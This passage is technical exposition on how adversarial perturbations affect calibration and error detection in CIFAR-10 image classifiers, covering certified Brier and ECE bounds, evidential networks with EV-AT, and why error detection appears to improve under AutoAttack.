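Suppose ten predictions each have a confidence of 0.9, nine of them are correct, and an attack can move each confidence only between 0.7 and 0.97. The Brier score is 0.09 without an attack and at most 0.175 with one. The limits alone can't give a tighter upper bound, but they may be wider than what a real attacker could achieve.

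ECE is harder to bound because errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall into the same bin. The worst case therefore depends on how the attacker spreads the predictions over the bins. A simple bound ignores the cancellation:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \frac1N\Bigl(\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_i)+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i\Bigr).$$

In the example it is 0.37, and the attacker can reach it because 0.7 and 0.97 lie in different bins. With narrow limits, correct and wrong predictions may have to share a bin, and then the true maximum is lower. Emde and colleagues search for that maximum with a numerical solver. The solver can miss the worst case, so its result is only an estimate.

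The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the best-calibrated networks among those with nearly the highest certified accuracy. In the last two columns, the first value is for adversarial training and the second is for the better of two methods that fine-tune the network on attacks against its calibration.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Bound on the Brier score | Estimated worst ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
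| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.087 / 0.081 | 0.109 / 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.109 / 0.102 | 0.278 / 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.289 / 0.194 | 0.493 / 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.363 / 0.249 | 0.564 / 0.471 |

A model that always reported a confidence of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 under any attack. The guarantee for adversarial training is worse than 0.25 at radii of 0.5 and above, and at a radius of 1 even the better fine-tuning method only matches 0.25.

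These radii, measured in Euclidean distance, are also small. The usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a distance of up to 1.7 on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.05 corresponds to changing every pixel value by only about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. The bounds also cover only images whose label has a guarantee at that radius. The method therefore gives useful guarantees against tiny changes, but not yet against the attacks researchers normally test.

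### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class instead of a probability. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. The probability of each class is its parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, $S$, as in Lu and colleagues' method for CLIP.

With ten classes and no evidence, every probability is 0.1. Evidence of 90 for "cat" alone raises the cat probability to 0.91. If "dog" also has evidence of 90, each gets 0.48. A larger total $S$ is meant to indicate lower epistemic uncertainty, but the theory behind this is disputed because no strictly proper scoring rule exists for learning such second-order distributions.

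In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) combined this design with adversarial training. Their method, EV-AT, searches for image changes that disturb the evidence and trains the network to keep $\log \alpha_k$ stable under them. They compared it with six other forms of adversarial training, using the same architectures and four kinds of data augmentation. The main test was AutoAttack, a standard combination of label attacks.

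The table shows averages over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. AUGRC is the chance of an undetected error, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT both train the network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy.

| Method | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 68.1% | 0.079 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.3% | 0.077 |
| IKL-AT | 69.9% | 0.080 |
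| EV-AT | 71.8% | 0.065 |

IKL-AT is more accurate than plain adversarial training but has a slightly worse AUGRC, so its confidence must be worse at separating errors from correct answers. EV-AT has the best accuracy and the best AUGRC.

The evidential output provides no robustness by itself. Without the term that keeps the evidence stable, accuracy under AutoAttack was 1%. EV-AT also perturbs the network's weights during training. With AugMix augmentation, removing this perturbation worsened AUGRC from 0.067 to 0.082, slightly worse than the 0.079 of plain adversarial training.

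### Why does error detection improve under attack?

In the benchmark, plain adversarial training with the basic augmentation had an AUROC of 0.87 for separating correct predictions from errors on clean images, but 0.97 under AutoAttack. The AUROC was also higher under attack for the other methods. This looks odd, because we wouldn't expect attacking a network to make its confidence more informative.

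One explanation is that the attack stops near the decision boundary. Ledda and colleagues (2023) saw uncertainty rise as a label attack approached the boundary and fall after the attack crossed it, so an error just past the boundary is easy to detect.

A comparison with PGD-100, a longer attack that takes 100 steps to raise the loss, supports this at least in part. For plain adversarial training with Cutout, which hides patches of the training images, AUGRC was 0.122 under AutoAttack and 0.155 under PGD-100. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC. AutoAttack left 52% accuracy, and PGD-100 is normally the weaker attack, so it should have left at least as much. If so, AUROC under PGD-100 was at most 0.84, which is below the 0.86 on clean images. The apparent improvement under AutoAttack, where AUROC was 0.97, is therefore absent under PGD-100.

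Stopping early is not the only possible cause, though. In its standard implementation, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to find an error. Suppose the true class leads by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 logits on five images, and an attack can shift each lead by 3:

| Images used for scoring | Wrong class leads by | True class leads by | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five shifted fully | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.75 |
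| Attack stops at the boundary | about 0 | 1, 3, 5 | 1 |
| Originals kept where the attack fails | 1, 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 1 |

Either mechanism is enough to make error detection look perfect. AutoAttack does not always stop near the boundary, since some of its component attacks keep raising the loss after the label has changed. The boundary explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. One could test it by comparing the network's confidence under the two attacks on only the inputs it misclassifies.

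PGD-100 also narrows EV-AT's advantage. With Cutout, its AUGRC under AutoAttack was 0.104, compared with 0.112 for TRADES-AWP. Under PGD-100, with entropy as the uncertainty score for every method, the values were 0.131 and 0.134. Both attacks target the label, so the results from Sournac and colleagues do not show how well EV-AT would withstand an attack on the entropy itself.
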